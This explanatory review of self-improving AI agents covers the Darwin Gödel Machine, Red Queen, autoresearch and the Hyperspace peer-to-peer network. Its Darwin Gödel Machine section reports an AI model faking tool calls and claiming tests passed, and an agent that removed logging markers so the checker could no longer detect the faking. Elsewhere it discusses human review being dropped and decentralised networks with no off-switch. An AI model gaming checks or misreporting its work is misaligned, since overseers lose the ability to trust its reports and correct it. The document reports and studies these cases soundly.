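# Self-improving AI agents without human intervention: forecasts, preconditions and safety concerns

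## What self-improvement without human intervention means

A self-improving AI agent is software, built around an AI model, that helps produce a better version of itself or of that model. It improves "without human intervention" when no person has to approve each change before it takes effect. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described the extreme case, in which machines design better machines, which go on to design better ones again. AI models now routinely do parts of this work, such as writing code, running experiments and producing some of their own training data, but the full version does not exist. *When AI builds itself* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and Anthropic adds that "we are not there yet". The term is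 also used more broadly for any improvement process whose gains make the system better at producing further gains.

### Models, scaffolds and agents

The models in question are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. On its own, a model answers once and stops. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory that let it act, see the result and act again over many steps. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also distinguish the model from the scaffold in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, but they call the scaffold a "harness".

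A scaffold is text and code, so anyone with access, which may include the agent itself, can read it, edit it and undo the edit. Weights, by contrast, change only through more training. That takes compute (processing power), and an engineer who looks at the new numbers learns little about what the model will do differently.

### One turn of the loop

Self-improvement is a repeating cycle of four steps. The system proposes changes, tests them, selects the ones worth keeping and adopts them. The next cycle starts from the updated system.

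A system named A-Evolve-Training ran four rounds of experiments on a model with 30 billion weights, over several weeks and without human intervention. In each round, it proposed changes to the training data and recipe, launched training runs to test them, read the scores, and decided what to keep. The result scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard and ranked eighth of roughly 4,000, while the best human entry scored 0.87. Chen and colleagues know of no published system that comes closer to an AI carrying out model development from end to end.

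The testing step needs an evaluator, which is the test, score or judge used to decide whether a change counts as an improvement. Partway through the A-Evolve-Training run, candidates were setting records on the system's own development score but did no better on the external target. The system detected this and began to treat a high development score as evidence against a candidate. Otherwise, the loop would have kept raising a score that no longer reflected performance on the external target.

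People can be involved at several points in such a cycle. Before it starts, someone chooses the objective and the range of changes the system may try. People did this for A-Evolve-Training, so "no human in the loop" describes only the run, not its set-up. During the run, someone can read the proposals and test results as they come. The strictest control is a human checkpoint between selection and adoption, where a change waits until a person has reviewed and approved it. After adoption, people can audit the changes and roll back mistakes, but this helps only if the mistakes are visible and later rounds have not already built on them.

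Checkpoints take time, and the delay matters more as the other steps speed up. Anthropic expects that if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude generates it, human review will become the bottleneck in AI development. That gives developers a reason to use fewer checks, even if nobody decides that they are unnecessary.

### Four meanings of "improving itself"

Researchers apply the word "self-improvement" to activities with very different stakes. In the mildest, a model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, as in Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023). The model's weights and scaffold don't change, so the gain disappears when the task ends. Huang and colleagues (2024) found, however, that models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and sometimes make it worse. In the Mirror Loop study, models from three providers went through ten rounds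 of self-criticism with nothing to check their answers against, and informational change fell by 55% across the rounds. A single verification step in the third round made informational change increase again.

An agent can also change its scaffold. It may rewrite its prompts, save a procedure for later use or edit its own source code, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. These changes accumulate from task to task, but their quality is uneven. On SkillsBench, which tests written procedures that agents load when needed, procedures written by people raised pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by models brought no measurable gain. Errors also do more harm when they persist, because a corrupted procedure in a library that many agents share will spread to all of them.

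Retraining the weights changes the model itself, so the gains last beyond the session. In STaR (2022), Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning on many problems, trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. Later methods such as Absolute Zero have the model invent the problems too. Continued improvement isn't guaranteed, however. Lin, whose work Chen and colleagues cite, trained models on code with a reward based on genuine checks, and saw the success rate climb and then collapse within a single run, sometimes almost to zero.

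Designing a successor is the largest of the four claims. The system would do an AI developer's whole job, from deciding what to build to training a new model and judging whether it should replace the old one. No published system does this for a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time, but some do parts of the job. For example, AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent, found faster routines for multiplying matrices, and Google used them in the infrastructure on which it develops AI.

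The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes an AI that trains a better successor from an AI that rebuilds itself while keeping its memories and goals intact. Only the first resembles current practice, and it risks misalignment, since the new model may pursue aims that neither its developers nor the older model intended. One commenter objects that the two lie on a continuum, which seems right for systems that already write much of their own tooling.

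### How far the loop is closed

Chen and colleagues sort their 1,250 papers along two axes. One records what the system improves: its behaviour in use, which takes in revised answers and scaffold changes alike (393 papers), its weights through a training phase (340), its evaluator (318), or the research process itself (139). The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The other axis records who validates the improvement, and has three settings:

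- Human-in-the-loop: a person reviews each change, as when a programmer accepts or rejects an assistant's suggestions one at a time.
- Human-on-the-loop: an automatic signal such as a test suite drives the cycle, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy.
- Closed loop: the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

Nearly all the surveyed work falls in the middle setting. Some of it started at the closed end, but researchers added outside checks after unaided self-criticism produced poor results. Chen and colleagues describe this change as "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability".

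The survey also distinguishes bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, where the system also rewrites the criteria for improvement. Few papers study closed loops of the open-ended kind, and the survey considers them the main safety concern.

These counts cover only a sample of published research. The search favoured recent and busy topics, 74% of the papers date from 2026, and one person classified them all. Companies publish only part of what they do, so the survey is weakest on the loops that are probably most advanced.

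*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement by autonomy, meaning the process runs without ongoing human annotation or correction, and continuity, meaning each round builds on the one before. The definition allows outside components such as teacher models and verifiers, provided the learning loop is fully automatic once it is running. A system could meet this definition whether or not a person can stop its output from reaching users.

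### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The expectation that such loops might lead to something more dramatic than a run of useful upgrades goes back to Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument takes only a few sentences, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the steps:

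1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better at designing machines than people are.
3. If people designed that machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself.
4. By similar reasoning the new machine can do the same, and so can each machine after it.
5. If each machine does what it is capable of, intelligence keeps rising from one generation to the next and leaves human intelligence far behind.

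Good named this outcome an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

The argument depends most on step 4, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He sees three ways it could fail: intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish. With diminishing returns, for example, a 10% gain in one generation might yield 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Gains that halve each time level off at about 21% in total, whereas a steady 10% per generation gives more than a hundredfold increase after fifty generations.

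In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad disputes this step of the argument, saying that good ideas usually become harder to find as a field advances. Researchers use economic models of AI research to try to measure how strong that effect is.

Two of Chalmers's refinements bring the argument closer to present systems. First, any system that can produce a significantly better version of itself, which can then do the same, would start the recursion, even if the first system is not above human level. Second, the argument works without a single quantity called intelligence. Programming ability could take its place if better programmers can build still better programmers. Other abilities would then rise only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability, so coding skill could explode without matching growth in, say, wisdom.

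Chalmers also qualifies his conclusion with the phrase "absent defeaters". Defeaters include disasters, disinclination and active prevention, so a checkpoint where a human can refuse a change is one. Good's argument therefore describes what a loop would do if nobody stopped it, and leaves open whether anyone would stop it.

### What a decentralised network adds

The discussion so far applies regardless of who owns the computers. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two arrangements that people often confuse in policy debates. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates machines at many sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many owners contribute machines and no central body coordinates them.

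Most networks of training chips rely on a central server through which the copies of the model synchronise, or on an organisation that assigns work to each machine. A peer-to-peer network aims to work without either. Its members exchange updates directly. New members join without approval from a central authority, and existing members verify the newcomers' work through cryptographic proofs. When a machine fails, the others reorganise and continue, and a replacement gets what it needs from its peers.

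The same robustness makes such a network hard to stop. A company that runs a loop on its own machines can switch them off. Even when a developer has publicly released a model's weights, running the model at scale takes specialised chips, typically in large data centres where authorities can intervene. A true peer-to-peer network would have no obvious point of intervention. Kryś and colleagues report that people who work on decentralised AI recognise this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution. The danger was still partly hypothetical when they wrote in mid-2025, because no training protocol was fully decentralised and models trained over the internet lagged behind others of similar size.

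A network like this has no natural place for a human checkpoint, because each owner can refuse an update on their own machines but nobody can refuse it for everyone. Decentralisation and loop closure are still separate properties. Volunteers could train a model together while people approve every change to it, and one company could run a closed loop in a single building. Evidence does not necessarily carry over from one arrangement to the other, or from small models to frontier ones.

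### Preconditions

For agents to keep improving AI models with nobody approving each change, five conditions have to hold together.

- The system needs enough skill for every step it takes over. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. Judging research plans is a weak point too: SoundnessBench tested twelve frontier models on 1,099 research proposals and found a pervasive bias towards optimism.
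- It needs a trustworthy evaluator. Chen and colleagues rank formal proof checkers highest, followed by tests that run code, then learned judges such as a second model, and last the model's own confidence. Demonstrated self-improvement has been stronger where the evaluator was stronger, a pattern they present as qualitative and not as a measured law. When a model grades its own work, training tends to reinforce the mistakes it is most confident about.
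- It needs compute, both to test proposals and to train on the results. Methods that let distant machines train together change where the compute can sit, Kryś and colleagues stress, without reducing how much of it the work takes.
- It needs a way to put changes into effect. For a scaffold, permission to edit files may be enough. New weights require control over a training run and over which model goes into service, and in a decentralised network other owners' machines have to accept the update as well.
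- Its gains have to feed further gains. A loop can make a model better at its tasks while leaving it no better at improving models. Lin and colleagues (2026) describe training pipelines in which learned behaviours survived from one campaign to the next but no knowledge of how to run the next campaign accumulated, a condition they call "scientific amnesia".

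## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that rewrites its own code

### The Gödel machine and its proofs

An early design for a self-rewriting program demanded a mathematical proof before every change. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program whose starting code has two parts. One part acts on the outside world, for example by steering a robot. The other searches for proofs. The program also holds a list of axioms, which state how its hardware behaves, what each computation costs, how its environment may respond, what its own starting code is and what counts as success. Success usually means the total reward that the machine can expect from the present moment *t* to the end of its life *T*:

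*u* = E[ *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t*+1) + … + *r*(*T*) ]

The proof searcher tests pairs of possible rewrites and proofs, looking for a proof that switching to the rewrite now gives a higher *u* than leaving the code as it is. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its code, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code as it is includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a rewrite that passes is also provably better than waiting. Under the same rule, the machine may change its definition of success only if the new definition is provably better by the standard of the old one.

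Such a machine could work without a human checking its changes, because the proof would serve as the check, as long as the axioms described the world and the goal correctly. Some proofs would be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating *u* exactly. But Schmidhuber notes that even a machine with unlimited compute would have to pass over some useful changes, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. He adds that a real machine would also miss every change whose benefit it could not prove with the time and memory it had.

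A developer who gives a coding agent built on a language model a new tool for running tests can't be sure the agent will improve. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the effect depends on how the model was trained and what it is working on, and that a tool that suits one set-up may hinder the agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to prove the effect in advance, so the practical way to find out is to add the tool and test the agent.

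### Testing in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly changes an agent's code, runs the changed agent on programming tasks and records the score. The agent is a Python scaffold around an existing commercial model. It edits only the scaffold, and the model's weights stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues say that such a system could in principle also rewrite its own training script, but they left this out because training takes so much compute. Autoresearch projects have since tried it on small models.

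The first agent is deliberately basic, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing, creating and overwriting whole files. It is the first entry in an archive, which grows as the system repeats the following cycle.

**Choosing a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few offspring. If an agent solves a share *α* of its tasks and has *n* children that can still edit code, its weight in the draw is

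*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.50, which drops to 0.10 once it has four working children. A childless agent that solves only 20% of its tasks gets about 0.05, so weak agents are still selected occasionally.

**Editing the scaffold.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed. It then suggests one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental reason why the agent couldn't also do the diagnosis. They used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them.

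**Scoring the child.** The child first attempts ten tasks to show that it can still edit code. If it can, it is tested on more tasks. On the more expensive of the two benchmarks, it attempts another 50, and then 140 more if it has solved over 40% and ranks among the top two in the archive.

A new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. In the main run, only 51.3% of new agents kept this ability. An agent can score lower than its parent and still join, because a weak agent may have strong descendants. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

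This process is recursive on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming tasks will also get better at editing its own code, since that is programming too.

### The experiments and their baselines

Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real Python repository and a description of a problem, then uses hidden tests to check whether the agent has fixed it. Polyglot has shorter exercises in several programming languages. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench. For Polyglot, they used Claude to edit their own code and OpenAI's smaller o3-mini to solve the exercises.

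After 80 iterations the best agent had gone from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, about level with the best open-source agent that people had designed and the benchmark's maintainers had checked. On the full Polyglot benchmark the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The comparison runs used a 50-task subset of Polyglot, on which the numbers are somewhat different:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
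|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: only the newest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification: the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Parent is always the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive there was almost no progress, because one bad edit hampered everything after it. In the run without self-modification, the starting agent edited all the others and never benefited from the improvements it made, yet the best agent still gained 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench. Search with a fixed editor therefore accounts for most of the gain, and self-modification for the other 11 points. On Polyglot, self-modification added 10 of the 24 points. Three repeats of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a gap of that size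 is probably not luck. The SWE-bench figure comes from a single run, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The first two comparison runs cost about $10,000 each.

The edits were sensible engineering. Agents learned to view part of a file and to replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one. Some of these improvements carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the scaffold that had evolved on SWE-bench, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% in the starting scaffold. The scaffold that had evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini helped other models much less, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Perhaps it mostly made up for weaknesses particular to o3-mini.

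These results date from 2025, and newer models have since scored higher. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.0% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Verified is also less trusted than it was. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and an audit of the top 30 SWE-bench agents found that about one in five "solved" patches was wrong but had passed weak tests. The comparison between versions in the table remains more informative than the 50% score.

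### A perfect score without the intended fix

Agents are ranked by their scores, so an agent can also rank higher by tricking the scorer. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when its input grew very long, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. An agent could therefore report that all tests had passed when it had run none. The team had the system try to fix this fault, using three SWE-bench tasks and 150 iterations.

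The scaffold wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool ran, and the checker counted a call as faked if the markers appeared in the model's own text. One agent scored 1.67 out of a possible 2.0 through real improvements, such as removing output that no tool had produced. Another scored 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage, but it had stopped logging the markers despite an instruction not to change them. The checker could therefore no longer detect faked calls, and the original fault remained.

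This wasn't visible in the score, but the archive's record of each edit showed that the one behind the perfect score had removed the markers. Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the checking code from the agents, because this kind of gaming was more frequent when agents could see it. Hiding it wasn't enough, because the checker depended on markers that came from code the agent could edit. The loop had recorded that agent as its best before anyone understood what had happened.

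They found nothing similar in the main experiments. The model that suggested improvements could see the hidden tests there, so the answers could have ended up in an agent's code, but they found no sign of this when they checked the logs and edits manually. They also warn that a loop scored only on coding could amplify misalignment over generations, a risk other teams have since tested directly.

### What later versions opened up

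Later systems mostly vary something that the Darwin Gödel Machine held fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changed how parents are chosen. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it estimates an agent's potential from the combined results of all its descendants, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine used the agent's own score. Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same line of work, changes its tools while working on a task.

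*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the diagnosis step, which people had written for programming and the agents could not alter. That step suits a coding agent, but an agent that gets better at poetry, to use the paper's example, does not get better at editing code as a result. *Hyperagents* combines the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the edits into one program, which can change all of itself, including how it makes changes.

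They tested it on predicting whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers. Median accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0% to 71%, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0%. These figures exaggerate the gain, because the starting agent failed simply by answering in the wrong format. A fairer comparison is with a Darwin Gödel Machine whose diagnosis step people had rewritten for this task, which reached 59%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the new version did about as well without human tailoring. Some of its methods, such as keeping a memory of past attempts, also helped it produce better agents for grading mathematics, which it had not worked on before. The models were still frozen, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that the results do not establish "unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

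*Evo²* (2026) changes weights and scaffold together. Its best scaffold solved 48.3% of unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks, against 41.0% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine in the same comparison. ELITE, the system in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), selects which changes to adopt without using the changed agents' benchmark scores. There is also commercial interest. Jeff Clune, a senior author on the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which raised more than $650 million within a few months, according to Schlak (2026) in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*.

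### The evaluation ceiling and the Red Queen method

A fixed test puts a limit, called the evaluation ceiling, on how far this kind of search can go. Once agents have learned everything the test can detect, better and worse versions get the same score, so the scores can no longer guide the search. Alex Iacob, a doctoral student at Cambridge, explains in the university's *The Red Queen hypothesis* that the test defines what counts as progress, so its quality limits how good the agent can become.

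Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the ceiling in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* with an agent that wrote research papers for a fixed AI reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, far more than human reviewers would, so its verdicts no longer distinguished good writing agents from better ones.

Their method also lets the evaluator improve. Its name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Each entry in the archive is a workspace with an agent that does the task, an evaluator that judges the results, and a third agent that edits both of them and itself. The search is divided into epochs. Within each epoch, one fixed evaluator judges every candidate, which keeps the scores comparable. The edits also produce rival evaluators, which the system tests on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples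 with trusted answers, such as real papers and the decisions people made on them.

At the end of an epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it scores higher on the anchor. To avoid promoting a rival that was just lucky, the system compares cautious estimates of their accuracy. For an evaluator with *S* right and *F* wrong answers, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution, which its true accuracy probably exceeds. Nine right out of ten gives about 0.64, while 80 out of 100 gives about 0.73, so the evaluator with the longer record wins despite its lower raw score. After a change of evaluator, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, replacements eventually stopped and the search kept returning to the same agents.

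They compared the method with a similar search whose evaluator never changed. For programming they used DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks, and OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. On 28 unseen tasks, the Red Queen agent solved 82.1%, the fixed-evaluator agent 75.0%, and the model in a plain scaffold 68.8%. The two evolved agents differed by only two tasks, 23 against 21, and each came from a single search. On Polyglot the Red Queen agent's lead was smaller, 71.7% against 69.9%, though its search cost less.

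The improving evaluator may also have contributed little to the DeepSWE result. That search used the benchmark's tests together with an evolving code reviewer. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, and Iacob and colleagues say that such verdicts gave the search almost no signal. The winning agent appeared before the last reviewer took over. Shared code may explain the result better, since 83% of the accepted code changes either touched parts that the programmer and the reviewer both used or edited both roles, so work on one could help the other.

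The method matters more where no automatic test exists. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the Red Queen writer's papers and 21.8% of the fixed-evaluator writer's, at a similar search cost. No person judged these papers, and one of the four reviewers came out of the Red Queen search. The reviewers also hardly agreed, with one accepting 2% of the Red Queen papers and another 81%. In writing Olympiad-level proofs, the best Red Queen agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a pipeline that people had designed for the purpose and 3.73 for the fixed-evaluator agent. Without the scores from the grader that had evolved alongside the Red Queen agent, that agent was about level with the human design, at 4.03 against 4.08, but still ahead of the fixed-evaluator agent at 3.60.

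The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search was biased toward AI-written papers, accepting them at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. The Red Queen system collected AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates, but it matched human decisions less often, 80% of the time compared with 88%.

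The anchor keeps an evaluator from drifting towards whatever its agents happen to produce. It also reintroduces a limit, though a higher one, because an evaluator can be tested only on distinctions that the trusted examples contain. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge this, and offer the extra reward for rejecting AI-written papers as a way to push evaluators further. But people chose that target too, after deciding that leniency towards AI writing was a fault.

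### What people still fixed in advance

The three main systems leave different parts open to change:

| Component | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Red Queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Tools, prompts and workflow | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| How the system decides what to edit | Fixed | Editable | Editable |
| How the system chooses parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments | Fixed |
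| Evaluator | Fixed | Fixed | Replaceable, if it does better on a fixed anchor |

Before the runs began, people also picked the tasks, the models and the budget. In the Red Queen work, they also set the schedule for replacing evaluators and supplied the trusted examples. Nobody approved individual edits during a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the loop was closed in that sense, although one team controlled the computers and could stop it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept the agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, monitored the scores and code changes, and did not use the resulting agents on real software. The Red Queen experiments on DeepSWE use a frontier model in this kind of loop, but the agents had no access to its weights and the experiments did not involve a decentralised network.

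Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that future systems include a part that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. The case of the missing markers shows that the records this evaluator reads would need the same protection as its code.

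## Autoresearch and Hyperspace: agents sharing experiments over a peer-to-peer network

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its scaffold but not the model's weights. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) applies the same cycle of proposing and testing changes to the code that trains a model, so each accepted change yields a model with new weights. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released it in March 2026. Within days, a company called Hyperspace had agents running similar loops and sharing results over a peer-to-peer network. This is the closest existing case to agents improving models across a decentralised network, though the models they improved were very small.

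### One file, five minutes, one score

Autoresearch depends on three files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and stays fixed. The second, *train.py*, contains the model's design and the whole training procedure, and is the only file the agent may edit. The third is a page of instructions in plain English, which a person writes and revises. The agent is an ordinary coding agent such as Claude or Codex, and Karpathy tells users to disable its permission checks so that it can work overnight.

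The agent edits *train.py*, trains a small model for exactly five minutes on one graphics chip (GPU), and reads the score. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the edit and builds the next experiment on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

The score is the validation loss, in bits per byte. It measures how well the trained model predicts text that it did not train on. If the text has *B* bytes and the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each successive token (a word or piece of a word), then

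bits per byte = −(1/*B*) × Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A model that predicts well needs fewer bits, so a lower score is better. Dividing by bytes keeps the comparison fair even if the agent changes how the model splits text into tokens.

The fixed time limit makes changes comparable on one machine, because a larger model scores better only if its gains outweigh its slower training. But a faster chip fits more training into five minutes, so Karpathy warns that results from different machines are not comparable. This becomes a problem again when many machines share a ranking.

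Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that some critics saw little new in autoresearch and compared it to AutoML, a set of methods that AI companies have long used to search automatically for better model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because in autoresearch a language model writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. The loop is old, but the experiments it tries are now better chosen.

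### The two-day run

In one overnight run of 126 experiments, the agent lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697, according to VentureBeat. Karpathy then left an agent working for two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat, his open-source project for training small chat models. The agent tried about 700 changes, and about 20 of them improved the model.

Karpathy applied those changes to a 24-layer model and measured the effect on the public "time to GPT-2" leaderboard, which tracks how long eight H100 chips take to train a model that outscores GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on the 22 tests in CORE. The time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an 11% gain on a project he had thought was already well tuned.

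That result is better evidence than the loop's own score, because it comes from a larger model, a different measure and repeated runs. For the previous record, nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists seven runs of identical code with CORE scores from 0.251 to 0.268. Three of the seven fell short of GPT-2's 0.2565, so a single run could have landed above or below GPT-2's score. With the agent's changes, five identical runs averaged 0.2690, even though Karpathy had shortened the training.

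The 20 changes therefore work together, but this doesn't prove that each of them helps. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, reports that some gains from one autoresearch session failed to reappear in the next, and Karpathy commented, "These things are fragile."

The loop was closed during the two days, since nobody approved individual edits, but a person still decided what to do with its output. Karpathy chose to try the changes on the larger model, set the length of training and ran the confirmation himself. The leaderboard's rules also let the maintainers reject a faster recipe if it bloats the code or seems unlikely to work at other model sizes.

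### From one agent to a network

Karpathy regards the single agent as a first step. He expects every frontier lab to use swarms of agents that tune small models together and promote the best ideas to larger and larger models, while "humans (optionally) contribute on the edges". He wrote on X that the aim is to emulate "a research community" of PhD students rather than a single one.

Hyperspace tried a version of this on volunteers' machines. Anyone can join through a browser tab or by installing a program, and the hardware ranges from laptops to H100s. Each node proposes a change to a small language model, trains it and records the loss. Hyperspace's *AGI* (2026), the network's public repository, describes three ways in which the results then travel:

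- **Gossip.** The node sends its result to its peers, which pass it on to theirs. This takes about a second.
- **Leaderboard.** Every node holds a copy of a ranking of each peer's best result. The copies merge automatically, whatever order the updates arrive in, and agree within about two minutes. A newcomer reads the ranking on joining.
- **Archive.** Agents upload results to GitHub, a site for sharing code, where each agent has its own branch that nobody merges into the main one.

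Before proposing its next experiment, an agent reads its peers' results and may copy and modify a better configuration. An agent with enough results also writes them up as a paper, which other agents score from 1 to 10. Papers that score 8 or more count as breakthroughs and feed into later proposals. This scoring by language models gives the network a second check on its results, though a weaker one than a training run.

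About every 90 seconds, nodes in the network prove cryptographically that they have carried out a matrix calculation. This shows that a node has working hardware and did the assigned calculation, but not that the losses it reports from its experiments are accurate. Hyperspace describes no step in which another node repeats an experiment before the result spreads.

No central server assigns the work, and no person approves an experiment. Some parts are still centralized, since newcomers connect through six fixed nodes and the permanent archive is in one company's GitHub repository. Shutting those down would hamper the network, but it wouldn't stop an agent already running on somebody's laptop.

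### The night of 8–9 March

On the night of 8–9 March 2026, 35 agents on the network ran 333 experiments without supervision. VentureBeat's account relies on Varun Mathur, Hyperspace's chief executive, and the figures come from the company. Agents with H100 GPUs found that they could use high learning rates, which change the weights more at each step. Agents on laptops, which could not train for as many steps, improved their results by changing how the starting weights were set. One of them found that Kaiming initialisation, a standard rule for scaling random starting weights, cut its loss by 21%. Mathur said that 23 other agents had adopted it within hours.

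Mathur also said that the agents had rediscovered in 17 hours techniques that took human researchers nearly eight years to formalise. "Rediscovered" overstates what the agents did, because the techniques, such as RMSNorm (which keeps the numbers inside a network at a stable scale), are standard, and a language model that proposes them was almost certainly trained on text describing them.

Hyperspace attaches a disclaimer to its hourly data: "No statistical significance testing. Interpret the numbers yourself." That is fair warning, because several of the numbers are hard to reconcile:

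- The top agent in the table for that night has 564 runs, more than the 333 that all the agents supposedly ran together.
- The figure of 23 adopting agents equals the number of *experiments* with Kaiming initialisation in the same summary. One agent may have run several of them.
- The ranking puts an H100 with a loss of 0.9966 above ordinary processors at 2.5 and higher. Differences in hardware could account for much of that gap.
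- Two of the top five agents owe their place at least partly to "extended training", in one case simply a run of 600 seconds. A model that trains for longer usually gets a lower loss, and autoresearch has a fixed time limit to rule out exactly this kind of win.

The later totals have similar problems. Hyperspace reports 660 agents and 27,247 experiments as of April 2026, but the same totals appear in a sample of its data dated 11 March. That sample counts only 1,369 machine-learning runs, 13 web-search runs and no finance runs. The company also says 32 nodes trained one language model together in 24 hours, which is different from sharing findings. It doesn't compare its results with those of the same agents working alone, so its figures can't show how much the sharing added.

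### The best of 100 useless changes

A loop that keeps whichever change scores best will sometimes keep one that scored well by chance. Training the same code twice gives slightly different scores, because the starting weights and other details are random. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes, none of which has any effect, and each score has a random error with standard deviation *s*. Most of the scores will lie within 2*s* of the baseline, but the best will on average look about 2.5*s* better. The average gain is about 1.0*s* for the best of 4 useless changes, 1.8*s* for 16, and 2.9*s* for 333, the number of experiments in Hyperspace's overnight run.

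In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) reran several versions of autoresearch's five-minute task with new random seeds and estimated the standard deviation *s* at about 0.0007 bits per byte. The best of 100 useless changes would therefore appear to gain about 0.0018. Karpathy's overnight improvement of 0.0282 is about 40 times *s*, so luck can't explain the total, though it could easily explain some of the smaller steps.

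The number of false steps is also easy to work out. If no change does anything, the *k*th change is kept only when it has the best score of the *k* + 1 recorded so far, counting the baseline, and the chance of that is 1/(*k* + 1). Over 100 changes the expected number kept is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

and over 700 changes it is about 6. An experiment log can therefore show half a dozen improvements, each one a new record, when nothing has improved. In real runs the number is probably lower, because most changes make the model worse and have a harder time winning by luck.

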